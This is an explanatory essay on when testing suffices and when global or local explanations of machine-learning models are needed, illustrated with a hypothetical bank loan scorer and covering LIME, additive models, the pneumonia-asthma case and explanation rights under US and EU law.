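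Later work is more favourable to test scores in general. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher accuracy on the usual test also tended to do better on data from changed conditions, although the relationship was weaker for some kinds of change. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a large difference in test scores can be a good reason to prefer one model even if equal scores are a poor reason to treat two models as the same.

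D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly for the behaviour an application requires. They describe three types of "stress test", which the bank could apply to its scorer as follows:

- A stratified test compares the error rates for different groups, such as first-time borrowers and people with a long credit history.
- A shifted test measures errors on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as applications from a later year.
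- A contrastive test changes one thing about an application, such as the branch code, and records how the score changes.

### The argument that reliability is enough

Several philosophers argue that good testing makes explanations unnecessary. Their arguments differ, but together they amount to this:

1. People are justified in relying on a process that gives right results often enough, even if they cannot follow how it works.
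2. Enough testing can show that an opaque model gives right results often enough.
3. Relying on a more accurate model leads to better decisions.
4. People can achieve the other aims of explanation, such as preventing discrimination, by other means.
5. Therefore people may use a well-tested model without an explanation, and should not give up accuracy to get one.

The first premise comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a version called computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Under this version, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. The paper names four sources of evidence that a simulation is this reliable: verification and validation, agreement between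 different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the position to medical AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) compares opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that plausible theories have sometimes led doctors to harm patients, and that clinical trials are a better guide. If a hospital prefers a less accurate model because staff can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

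Krishnan (2020) defends the fourth premise in *Against Interpretability*. She argues that developers can find and correct discrimination by examining a model's outcomes and training data. The health algorithm that predicted costs instead of need supports this claim, because researchers found its fault by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses.

A recent version of the argument, in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), holds that people can trust an unexplained model if it is both reliable and justifiable, meaning roughly that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. To show that understanding does not guarantee trust, the paper imagines a transparent system for allocating organs that slightly lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who learned of this rule would trust the system less. But the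 example also gives a good reason to look for such rules, because in an opaque system the same rule might affect too few people to show up in the overall results.

### Replies to the argument

The shortcut cases count against the second premise, that testing can show a model is reliable. Researchers had compared classifiers on PASCAL VOC for years without discovering the tags. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* describes related objections from other philosophers. Duede argues that estimating a model's reliability may require knowing whether it obeys certain principles. Scorzato argues that reliability is harder to assess when a model is less interpretable.

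Even if these cases call for better tests, explanations can help by suggesting tests that nobody had thought of. The researchers confirmed the horse classifier's shortcut with a test, by editing the tag out. With hindsight, it would be easy to include that test in any evaluation, but they had no reason to try it until a heatmap drew their attention to the corner of the image.

A good test score is also not enough under computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek require that the methods used to establish reliability be shown to be reliable too, and a held-out test meets this condition only if its data represent the cases in which the model will be used. Part of their evidence comes from comparing a simulation with the mathematical model that scientists wrote for it, which isn't possible for a trained model because it has no such original.

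Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that computational reliabilism would rule out a system that rated people's criminality from their faces, even if it did well in a technical test, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality. Experts can make this judgement because they know the system uses faces, but they could not have judged the horse classifier in the same way without first discovering the tag.

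In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), Buijsman also criticizes London's comparison with drugs. He argues that a model that helps with diagnosis is more like a decision than a treatment, and that doctors can give reasons for their decisions even when they cannot explain how a treatment works. London could answer that the doctor's reason is often just that the treatment has worked before. A bigger difference is that a clinical trial gives the drug to patients and follows what happens to them, whereas a held-out test reuses old records. A hospital that ran a clinical trial of a diagnostic model would have much better evidence for the second premise.

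In the 2026 paper, Buijsman objects mainly to the third premise, that a more accurate model leads to better decisions. In important matters a person usually makes the final decision, and may trust the model too little or too much. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

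Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters helped by a system with 85% accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those whose system had 75% accuracy.

These results show that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the quality of the final decisions, but not that explanations would improve those decisions. Buijsman acknowledges that common types of explanation have made little or no difference in most experiments, although a few studies with explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. The bank could also respond with more testing, by measuring how well its loan officers decide with and without the scorer.

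Buijsman disputes the fourth premise, arguing that other methods do not replace everything explanations do. Krishnan suggests that when a model and a person disagree, it helps to know which features the model used. But if both used the same features and reached different conclusions, someone still has to work out which weighting was better. Mistakes are also easier to correct when people know their cause.

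Other philosophers deny that the first premise is enough to justify important decisions about people. Vredenburgh, for example, argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests and challenge unfair treatment. They would need them even if a model made no more mistakes than its alternatives. But this argument mainly supports explaining individual decisions, rather than the model as a whole.

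Robbins (2019) raises another objection, which applies to any attempt to check models against expectations. Robbins argues that people can use an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, they could write the rules by hand instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a performance without being able to write instructions for it. Most of us can tell a good driver from a bad one but could not write a program that drives. Similarly, the bank can know that the branch code should not matter without knowing exactly how much weight to give income and debt.

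The argument from reliability is therefore strongest when the tests closely resemble actual use and people care only about the results. Whether it applies to a given model depends on what tests its owners can run.

### When testing is enough

Biecek and Samek propose a scale for how demanding an evaluation is. The examples for the loan scorer are invented.

| Level | What the evaluator does | Example for the loan scorer |
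|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or uses the model for a new task without checking it | The bank uses a scorer for car loans to assess personal loans. |
| 1 | Measures errors on the training data | The bank tests the scorer on the applicants it learned from. |
| 2 | Measures errors on separate but similar data | The bank holds back a random fifth of its records. |
| 3 | Measures errors on data from another time, place or source | The bank trains on older records and tests on the latest year. |
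| 4 | Searches for failures with limited access to the model's internal structure | Staff submit invented applications to see which false statements lower the score. |
| 5 | Searches for failures with full access to the model | Staff use the parameters to calculate which small changes move the score most. |

An ordinary held-out test is a level 2 evaluation. Biecek and Samek report that audit teams in financial institutions use level 3 for some models, such as credit-scoring models, but that evaluations at the higher levels are rare.

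A level 3 test would reveal the Harbour shortcut if the latest year included the recovery. This kind of test did reveal the problem with the COVID-19 models when DeGrave and colleagues used X-rays from other hospitals. But it would have missed the copyright tags if the new photographs had come from the same website. Evaluators have to choose which difference to test, and they can only test those they have thought of.

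Four considerations help in deciding whether such tests are enough.

Tests should cover the cases in which the model will be used, because an average score can hide a group for which the model works badly. Biecek and Samek cite a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which found invented sentences in about 1% of transcripts. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, because the model filled their long pauses with made-up statements. Testing on typical speakers would have revealed little of this problem.

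**How soon errors show.** A shop that predicts tomorrow's bread sales learns the next evening how wrong it was. The bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The scorer may have assessed thousands of people before the bank's records show a fault.

The harm a model's errors can do depends on what the model is used for. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening at most, while a wrongly refused loan can do lasting harm to the applicant that the bank cannot easily put right.

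Whether test results are enough depends partly on whether conditions will shift. A model that inspects identical parts under fixed lighting in one factory may do nearly the same task for years. Loan applicants change with the economy, and some will adjust what they report once they learn what raises their score.

As a practical rule, testing is enough if the tests cover the situations in which the model will be used, errors are noticed quickly, and conditions are stable or closely monitored. The less serious the errors, the less strictly these requirements need to hold. If errors are serious and even one requirement is clearly not met, an explanation of the whole model is worth obtaining, because it may reveal a dependence that the available tests cannot detect.

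The one exception is when the purpose includes a requirement about how the model works, because no error rate can show whether the model meets it. A contrastive test can show this for a single requirement, such as the one about the branch code. But to find influences that nobody listed, the bank needs an explanation of how the whole scorer works.

The loan scorer meets few of the conditions for relying on tests alone. Its errors are costly and appear late, the records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the economy will change. The bank should still run every test it can, because a scorer can use all the right inputs sensibly and be too inaccurate to use.

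## Choosing between an account of the whole model and reasons for one outcome

To find out whether its scorer bases every applicant's score on their own finances, the bank needs either a global explanation of the scorer or local explanations of individual scores. The choice depends on the claim the bank wants to support.

A claim that the scorer is fit for its purpose is about every applicant the purpose covers, while a local explanation is about only one. For example, the bank expects the branch code to have no effect on anyone's score if their finances stay the same. A local explanation showing that the branch code raised one applicant's score by 40 points is enough to show that this expectation is false. If the explanation instead shows no effect, it confirms the expectation for only one applicant out of thousands. Local explanations can therefore show that a model is unfit, but they cannot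 show that it is fit unless there is some reason to think the unexamined cases are similar.

Going from the whole model to one case is easier. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) points out that anyone who can interpret a model globally can also explain a single prediction. If the bank knows the scorer's complete rule, it can enter one applicant's figures and see what produced the score. A summary such as "the score rises with debt" is not detailed enough for this.

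### Picking a few representative cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. A doctor reading one diagnosis has to decide whether to act on it, while a hospital considering buying the system has to judge the model as a whole.

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain single predictions. To explain why a classifier put a document in a certain category, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The words with the largest weights form the explanation. The weighted sum only has to match the classifier for documents close to the original,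 and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter there may not matter overall, or the reverse.

For the model as a whole they propose SP-LIME, which chooses a few cases for a person to read. It has three steps:

1. Run LIME on every case in a collection and record which features each explanation uses, and how strongly.
2. Give each feature an importance score, the square root of its total weight across all the explanations. Features that help to explain many cases get the highest scores.
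3. Pick the case whose explanation covers the most important features. Then keep adding whichever case contributes the most importance not yet covered, until there are as many cases as the person is willing to read.

This step-by-step selection always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

The researchers tested the method on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate in a held-out test, but it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. This word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, was only 88.6% accurate in the held-out test. On web pages about the two subjects from other sources, however, the second classifier was 69.0% accurate and the first 57.3%, so anyone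 relying on the held-out test would have chosen the worse classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who were not machine learning experts and showed them explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six posts. They were good at choosing the better classifier, and did better when SP-LIME had selected the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

The misleading words in this experiment were common, though. Someone who reads six random training posts has about a 77% chance of seeing one that contains "Posting". A rare feature is harder to find, and SP-LIME gives rare features low importance. In the paper's example of five documents and five words, SP-LIME selects two documents that cover four of the words and leave out one that few documents use.

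### How many explanations it takes to find a rare rule

Suppose the scorer judges applicants by income and debt, except that it gives everyone from the Hilltop branch a score high enough for the bank to refuse them. Hilltop supplies 20 of the 1,000 applicants. A validator draws applicants at random, with replacement, and reads a correct local explanation of each score. Assume an explanation mentions the branch only if the applicant came from Hilltop.

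Each draw has a 98% chance of missing Hilltop, so the chance that n draws all miss it is 0.98 to the power n.

| Explanations read | Chance of missing the Hilltop rule |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 149 | 4.9% |
| 228 | 1.0% |

The validator has to read 149 explanations to bring the chance of missing the rule below 5%, or 138 if none is drawn twice. The number could be higher, because some Hilltop applicants may also have large debts, and their explanations might mention the debt instead of the branch. If only 10 of the 20 explanations mentioned the branch, the validator would have a 61% chance of missing the rule after reading 50 explanations, and would need to read 299 to get below 5%.

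Sampling only refusals reduces the number of explanations a validator needs. If the bank refused 200 applicants, including the 20 from Hilltop, the validator would need just 29 explanations. But this works only for faults that lead to refusals, so it would miss a rule that approved everyone from one branch.

SP-LIME would do well in this example because it explains all 1,000 scores before choosing which to show. If each explanation gives a weight of 1 to every feature it uses, income and debt each have an importance of about 31 (the square root of 980), and the Hilltop code has about 4.5 (the square root of 20). SP-LIME would first select an ordinary applicant, whose explanation covers income and debt. Another ordinary applicant would add nothing, so it would next select one from Hilltop. But with hundreds of features, many others could have an importance above 4.5, and the validator might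 stop reading before reaching a Hilltop case.

The calculation also assumes that validators recognise the rule when they see it. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, caution that conclusions from a few examples are open to confirmation bias. Data and explanations can both be noisy, so people may dismiss a real pattern they did not expect or accept a false one they expected. A validator who has read 50 sensible explanations could easily treat a single mention of Hilltop as a glitch.

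### How an average can hide the rule

Instead of sampling, the bank could measure how much each feature matters on average across all applicants. But the Hilltop rule affects only 2% of them. Suppose applying at Hilltop adds 60 points to an applicant's score, and applying at any other branch adds nothing. The average effect of an applicant's actual branch is then 1.2 points. If debt changes scores by 15 points on average, the branch code will look unimportant in a ranking of features, although it decides the outcome for 20 people.

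Effects can also cancel out. Carrillo and colleagues describe this problem with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. If a feature raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others, the average may hardly move. For example, if a scorer added 30 points for half the applicants with a certain feature and subtracted 30 for the other half, the feature would seem to have no effect.

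Some methods build a global account by combining the local explanations of many cases. Those that average the explanations have the same weakness. For example, Engelmann and colleagues average heatmaps of retinal photographs to show which parts of the eye a network generally uses. If the network relied on a scanner mark in 2% of the photographs, the average heatmap would probably show the mark only faintly.

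A global account adequate for the check must therefore include the exceptions as well as the general tendency. Comparing each branch's average score among applicants with similar finances would reveal the Hilltop rule. This is easy with four features, but with hundreds nobody can try every way of dividing up the cases.

### Which kind is harder to compute

Explaining one output takes less work than explaining a whole model for some types of model and some questions, but not for others, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They studied models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. One of their questions concerns sufficient sets, which are sets of features that determine the outcome whatever the values of the other features. A set can be sufficient for one case or for every possible case.

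For example, suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least 4 points. It gives 3 points for no missed payments, 2 for a high income and 2 for low debt. An applicant who meets all three conditions has 7 points. Payment record and income alone give 5, so they are a sufficient set for this applicant. They are not sufficient for the whole model, because an applicant with no missed payments and a low income needs low debt to be approved. The smallest set that determines the outcome for every applicant contains all three features.

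The points system is a linear model, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each feature. For one case, a program can easily find the smallest sufficient set in such a model. It starts with the features that contribute most to the outcome and adds others until the rest can no longer change it. For the whole model, the program has to check whether each feature could ever change the decision, by searching for a combination of the other features that falls just short of the threshold. This is trivial with three features, but with hundreds of features and uneven point values, no known method is fast in every case. No such method exists if P ≠ NP, a standard assumption in computer science, is correct.

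For decision trees, by contrast, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easier for the whole model than for a single case. A single case can have an enormous number of sufficient sets from which no feature can be dropped, so finding the smallest may take a very long search. Bassan and colleagues proved that a whole model has only one such set. A program can therefore find it by starting with all the features and dropping each one that isn't needed, in any order.

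Both versions are hard for neural networks, but the one about the whole model is again easier. A program can answer it by calling a verification tool (software that proves statements about a network) a number of times proportional to the number of features. For a single case, the number of calls can grow exponentially.

Bassan and colleagues also proved that every feature either decides the outcome for at least one possible input or never matters. To show that the branch code never matters, the bank would have to establish that there is no possible input for which it decides the outcome. This may take too long for a large network, even with a verification tool.

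These results apply to exact answers in the worst case, and they assume that every combination of inputs is possible, including some that no real applicant would have. Other questions give different results. For any of these models, a program can easily run the model again with a new value for one feature to check whether that change would alter one applicant's outcome. The bank therefore cannot assume that local explanations always take less computation, and it should choose an explanation based on the claim it wants to support.

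### Describing an outcome and justifying it

Discussions of explanation often combine two separate issues, scope and force. Scope is whether an explanation covers one outcome (local) or the whole model (global). Force is whether the explanation only describes what led to an outcome or also shows that the outcome was right.

| Scope | Description only | Description and justification |
|---|---|---|
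| One applicant | Local explanation: two missed payments raised this applicant's score. | Local justification: two missed payments raised the score, and they are a good reason to expect that this person will default. |
| All applicants | Global account: the scorer uses income and debt, except for applicants from Hilltop. | A case that the scorer's rules are sound, which belongs to the final verdict on the model. |

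A correct local explanation may describe a very bad decision. "You applied at Hilltop" accurately explains a refusal but does not justify it.

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations of a model can supply reasons at all. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that they can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People normally assess human decisions by the reasons given for them. To assess a council's ban on tall buildings, they ask which considerations persuaded its members, and nobody asks for brain scans.
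2. A model that takes over a human decision-maker's role should, other things being equal, meet the same standard.
3. Stated reasons are useful because they are brief enough to understand and because they help to predict what the decision-maker will do.
4. An explanation of a model can have both properties without reproducing the model's internal calculations.
5. Such an explanation is therefore often enough for someone to assess whether the model's decision was justified.

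Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims when this helps to predict its behaviour. Zerilli's example is a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and links Hispanic heritage with criminality. A prisoner who learned this could challenge the rating without knowing anything else about the tool.

He writes that explanations "merely purport to justify" an action, and someone who knows the field has to judge whether the reasons are good. Sometimes even an expert cannot tell, for instance when a model relies on a correlation that nobody can explain.

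Baum and colleagues defend a similar position in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Graff replies to both works in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), where he considers the two main views of what it means to explain an action by reasons. On the first view, a reason is a state that causes or disposes the decision-maker to act and that includes seeing something as counting in favour of the action. Graff argues that it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could fit this description. On the second view, a reason shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff argues opaque models lack. He recommends treating explanations of models as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead people to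 rely on models too much.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the comparison with people in Zerilli's second step. When people give a reason, they often feel bound to act consistently with it afterwards. A loan officer who tells one applicant that debt was the problem will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. Explaining one of the scorer's outputs doesn't change its parameters, so it does nothing to make later outputs consistent with that explanation. This is another reason not to treat a local explanation as evidence of a general rule.

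The bank can avoid most of this dispute, because if the branch code caused a refusal, the bank knows that the decision used something it wanted to exclude, whether or not anyone calls the code the scorer's "reason". The wording matters more in letters to applicants. "The scorer considers Hilltop customers unreliable" attributes to the scorer a judgement that nobody made. The letter could describe only what happened by saying "the branch code raised your score".

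Even if Zerilli is right, he does not show that local explanations are enough to validate a model. His argument concerns whether particular decisions are justified, and he acknowledges that preventing malfunctions and improving a system may require a deeper understanding of how it works. He also notes that a rule that explains one decision may not hold for the model's other decisions.

### Who needs which explanation

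Developers need an account of the whole model to correct it, because a change that fixes one output may affect many others. Validators and regulators need one because they assess claims that cover every case.

An applicant refused a loan may want to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts were correct, and what would have changed the result. A local explanation can answer these questions. It can also help a professional who is about to act on a prediction. According to Engelmann and colleagues, an explanation of a single scan lets a clinician try to follow the model's prediction and directs their attention to possible signs of disease. But the explanation is available only after the scan is taken, and an expert may not be available to read it. They argue that explaining the whole model beforehand reduces the need to examine every case.

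Sometimes an individual needs more than a local explanation. An applicant who learns that the branch code led to a refusal has good grounds for a complaint, but cannot tell whether the bank refused everyone from Hilltop. Showing unequal treatment requires comparing applicants, and usually only the bank or a regulator has the records to do so.

### What the law gives a refused applicant

Laws on explaining automated decisions to individuals mostly require a local explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants an adverse action notice, which must either state the specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Failing to reach the required score does not count as a specific reason. Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender must disclose the actual reasons even if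 their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice therefore gives a local explanation without justifying the decision. If the branch code was a main reason for a refusal, the bank would have to list it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the people affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

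Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice clarified these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank may therefore be unable to avoid Article 22 by having an officer approve whatever the scorer recommends. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

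Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, which here is the bank. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most types of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

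| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit and some other unfavourable credit decisions, with or without a model | The specific main reasons | In force since the 1970s |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic, with human review in many cases | 25 May 2018 |
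| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the amended Act |

On the wording of the amended AI Act, Article 86 already applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, apart from the postponed rules for high-risk systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions.

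Loan applicants may not benefit from the Article 86 right yet, however. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules on that classification do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already in service before that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its scorer in 2026 could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it even in 2028, as long as it has not redesigned the scorer.

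The Act's closest equivalent to a global account is the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare. According to the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, the documentation must include the system's general logic, its main classification choices, what it is meant to optimise and the relevance of its parameters. This requirement is among those postponed for credit scoring. A provider might try to meet it by describing the design, for example by saying that training minimises errors in predicting default. That would also be true of the Hilltop scorer, so a validator would still have to find out what rule the training had produced.

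## Getting an account from a readable model or from inputs and outputs

A bank can get a global account of its scorer in two ways. It can train a scorer simple enough for people to read, so that the model itself is the account, or it can keep an opaque scorer and summarise how the scores change with the inputs. The readable scorer is worth trying first, because every summary of an opaque model leaves something out, and what it leaves out could include a fault.

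A bank that buys its scorer may not have this choice, because it may only be able to enter applications and see the scores. The methods for summarising opaque models can work with this access, although some also need records of what happened to the applicants.

### Models made of curves

The simplest loan scorer multiplies each figure by a fixed number, so every additional unit of debt raises the score by the same amount. A generalised additive model replaces each of these multiplications with a curve:

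score = baseline + f1(income) + f2(debt) + f3(payment history) + f4(branch)

Each curve can have any shape, and training finds the shapes that fit the records best. The "curve" for the branch code is a set of bars, one for each branch. A person can read the whole model by looking at four graphs, and can work out one applicant's score by adding the values from each graph to the baseline. If an additive scorer penalised everyone from the Hilltop branch by 60 points, Hilltop's bar would stand far above the others, and nobody would need to sample applicants to find the rule.

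When the model predicts a probability, the sum is usually on a scale called log-odds, and a fixed formula converts it:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 10%. Adding 1 to the score raises this to about 23%.

A purely additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, debt may matter more for people on low incomes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, add terms for a few pairs of inputs. Their procedure first fits a curve for each input, then keeps the pairs that best explain the remaining errors. A person can read each pair's term as a coloured map with one input on each axis.

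### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

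The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals considered these patients very vulnerable and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

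The records therefore showed how patients fared with the care they received, while the hospitals wanted to know who would be safe without it. If the hospitals had used a model to send asthma patients home because of their good survival rate, those patients would have lost the treatment that produced it.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

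About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs on records of 14,199 patients from the same project, of whom 10.9% had died. The model had one term for each of its 46 inputs and ten more for pairs of inputs. Its graph for asthma showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk. The researchers say the model could be repaired by deleting this graph or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing it requires other medical evidence, because the records do not show what happens to asthma patients who go untreated.

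The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Nobody on the original project had noticed either effect. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because the records contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated any rate in this range as normal and entered 0. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out a flaw in the model.

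A readable model has a big advantage for the check. An expectation list covers only what its writers thought of, but someone who goes through all 56 graphs will also see effects missing from the list.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The unrepaired version would score better on a held-out test for either use, because the patients in the test also received the usual care.

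### What a readable model costs in accuracy

People often assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with two kinds of opaque model on the pneumonia records and on a much larger dataset used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each model.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia | Readmission |
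|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and about as well as the best opaque model on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so they would score roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model.

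These results come from medical records, in which most inputs already mean something to an expert. They can't be extended to photographs or text, where a single pixel or letter means very little and a curve for each one would be useless. Newer opaque models may also be more accurate than those of 2015. The bank can compare readable and opaque models for its own scorer by training both on its records. If the readable model is about as accurate, the bank has little reason to use the opaque one.

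However, equally accurate models can work in different ways, so the bank cannot train an additive scorer, read its graphs, and assume the graphs also describe the neural network it plans to use. If several scorers are equally accurate, though, the bank can choose one that makes little use of the branch code.

### When a model counts as readable

An additive model can still have too many terms to be readable. The readmission model had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues gave local explanations of its predictions for three patients instead of trying to go through every term.

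*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model is explainable as a whole. Someone divides the model into parts and writes a statement about what each part does, with evidence that the statement is true. They then do the same for the way the parts combine, working upwards until one statement covers everything between the inputs and the output. The model passes if every part and every combination has a valid statement that the intended audience can understand. Passing is enough to show that a model is explainable, but a model that fails might still be explainable in some other way.

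The requirement about combinations excludes very large models. Anyone can state what each weight does in a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, but saying that the 10,000 contributions add up tells the reader almost nothing about the model as a whole unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups.

Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over five years. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. It has 12 inputs and three interactions, with separate versions for women and men, and its formula is:

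risk = 1 − S^exp(sum of the terms)

S is the chance that a reference patient will go five years without such an event. The reference patient has average age, blood pressure and cholesterol and none of the other risk factors. For women S is 0.9832, so a reference woman's risk is about 1.7%. Smoking multiplies the exponent by 1.86, which raises her risk to about 3.1%.

The full explanation consists of 12 statements about single inputs, four about groups of inputs (such as the three kinds of medicine), and one about the whole. According to the statement about diabetes, the disease roughly doubles the risk at age 40 but raises it by less than half at 70. According to another, patients who take drugs that lower blood pressure have a risk 34% to 40% higher, other things being equal. This is because doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at risk. As with asthma, treatment decisions have shaped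 the data, and someone who read the higher risk as an effect of the drugs would draw a dangerous conclusion.

PREDICT shows that people can explain a working clinical model completely, but also that they can easily make mistakes even when the model is readable. Merry and colleagues had a generative AI tool draft the explanation, then checked it by hand against the original publications. Yet one statement gives the extra risk for former smokers as 15% to 25%, while the figures cited as evidence show an increase of 8% to 9%. Readers can catch this error only because they can check the statement against the model's coefficients.

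The test requires a lot of judgement, because it depends on what an audience accepts as evidence and finds understandable. It also checks only whether the explanation is true of the model, and as Merry and colleagues point out, a fully explainable model can still be wrong about the world.

### Permutation importance

If the bank has to work with an opaque scorer, a common starting point is to measure how much each input matters. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, does this by scrambling one input at a time:

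1. Run the model on a set of records with known outcomes and calculate its average error.
2. Shuffle one column, such as the branch codes, so that each applicant receives another applicant's value. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model again and calculate the new average error.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

importance of input j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original data

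A large result means the model's accuracy depends heavily on the input. The result is a single number, so it does not show whether the input raises or lowers the output, or for whom. Like other averages, it can also hide a rule that applies only to a small group, such as the applicants from Hilltop.

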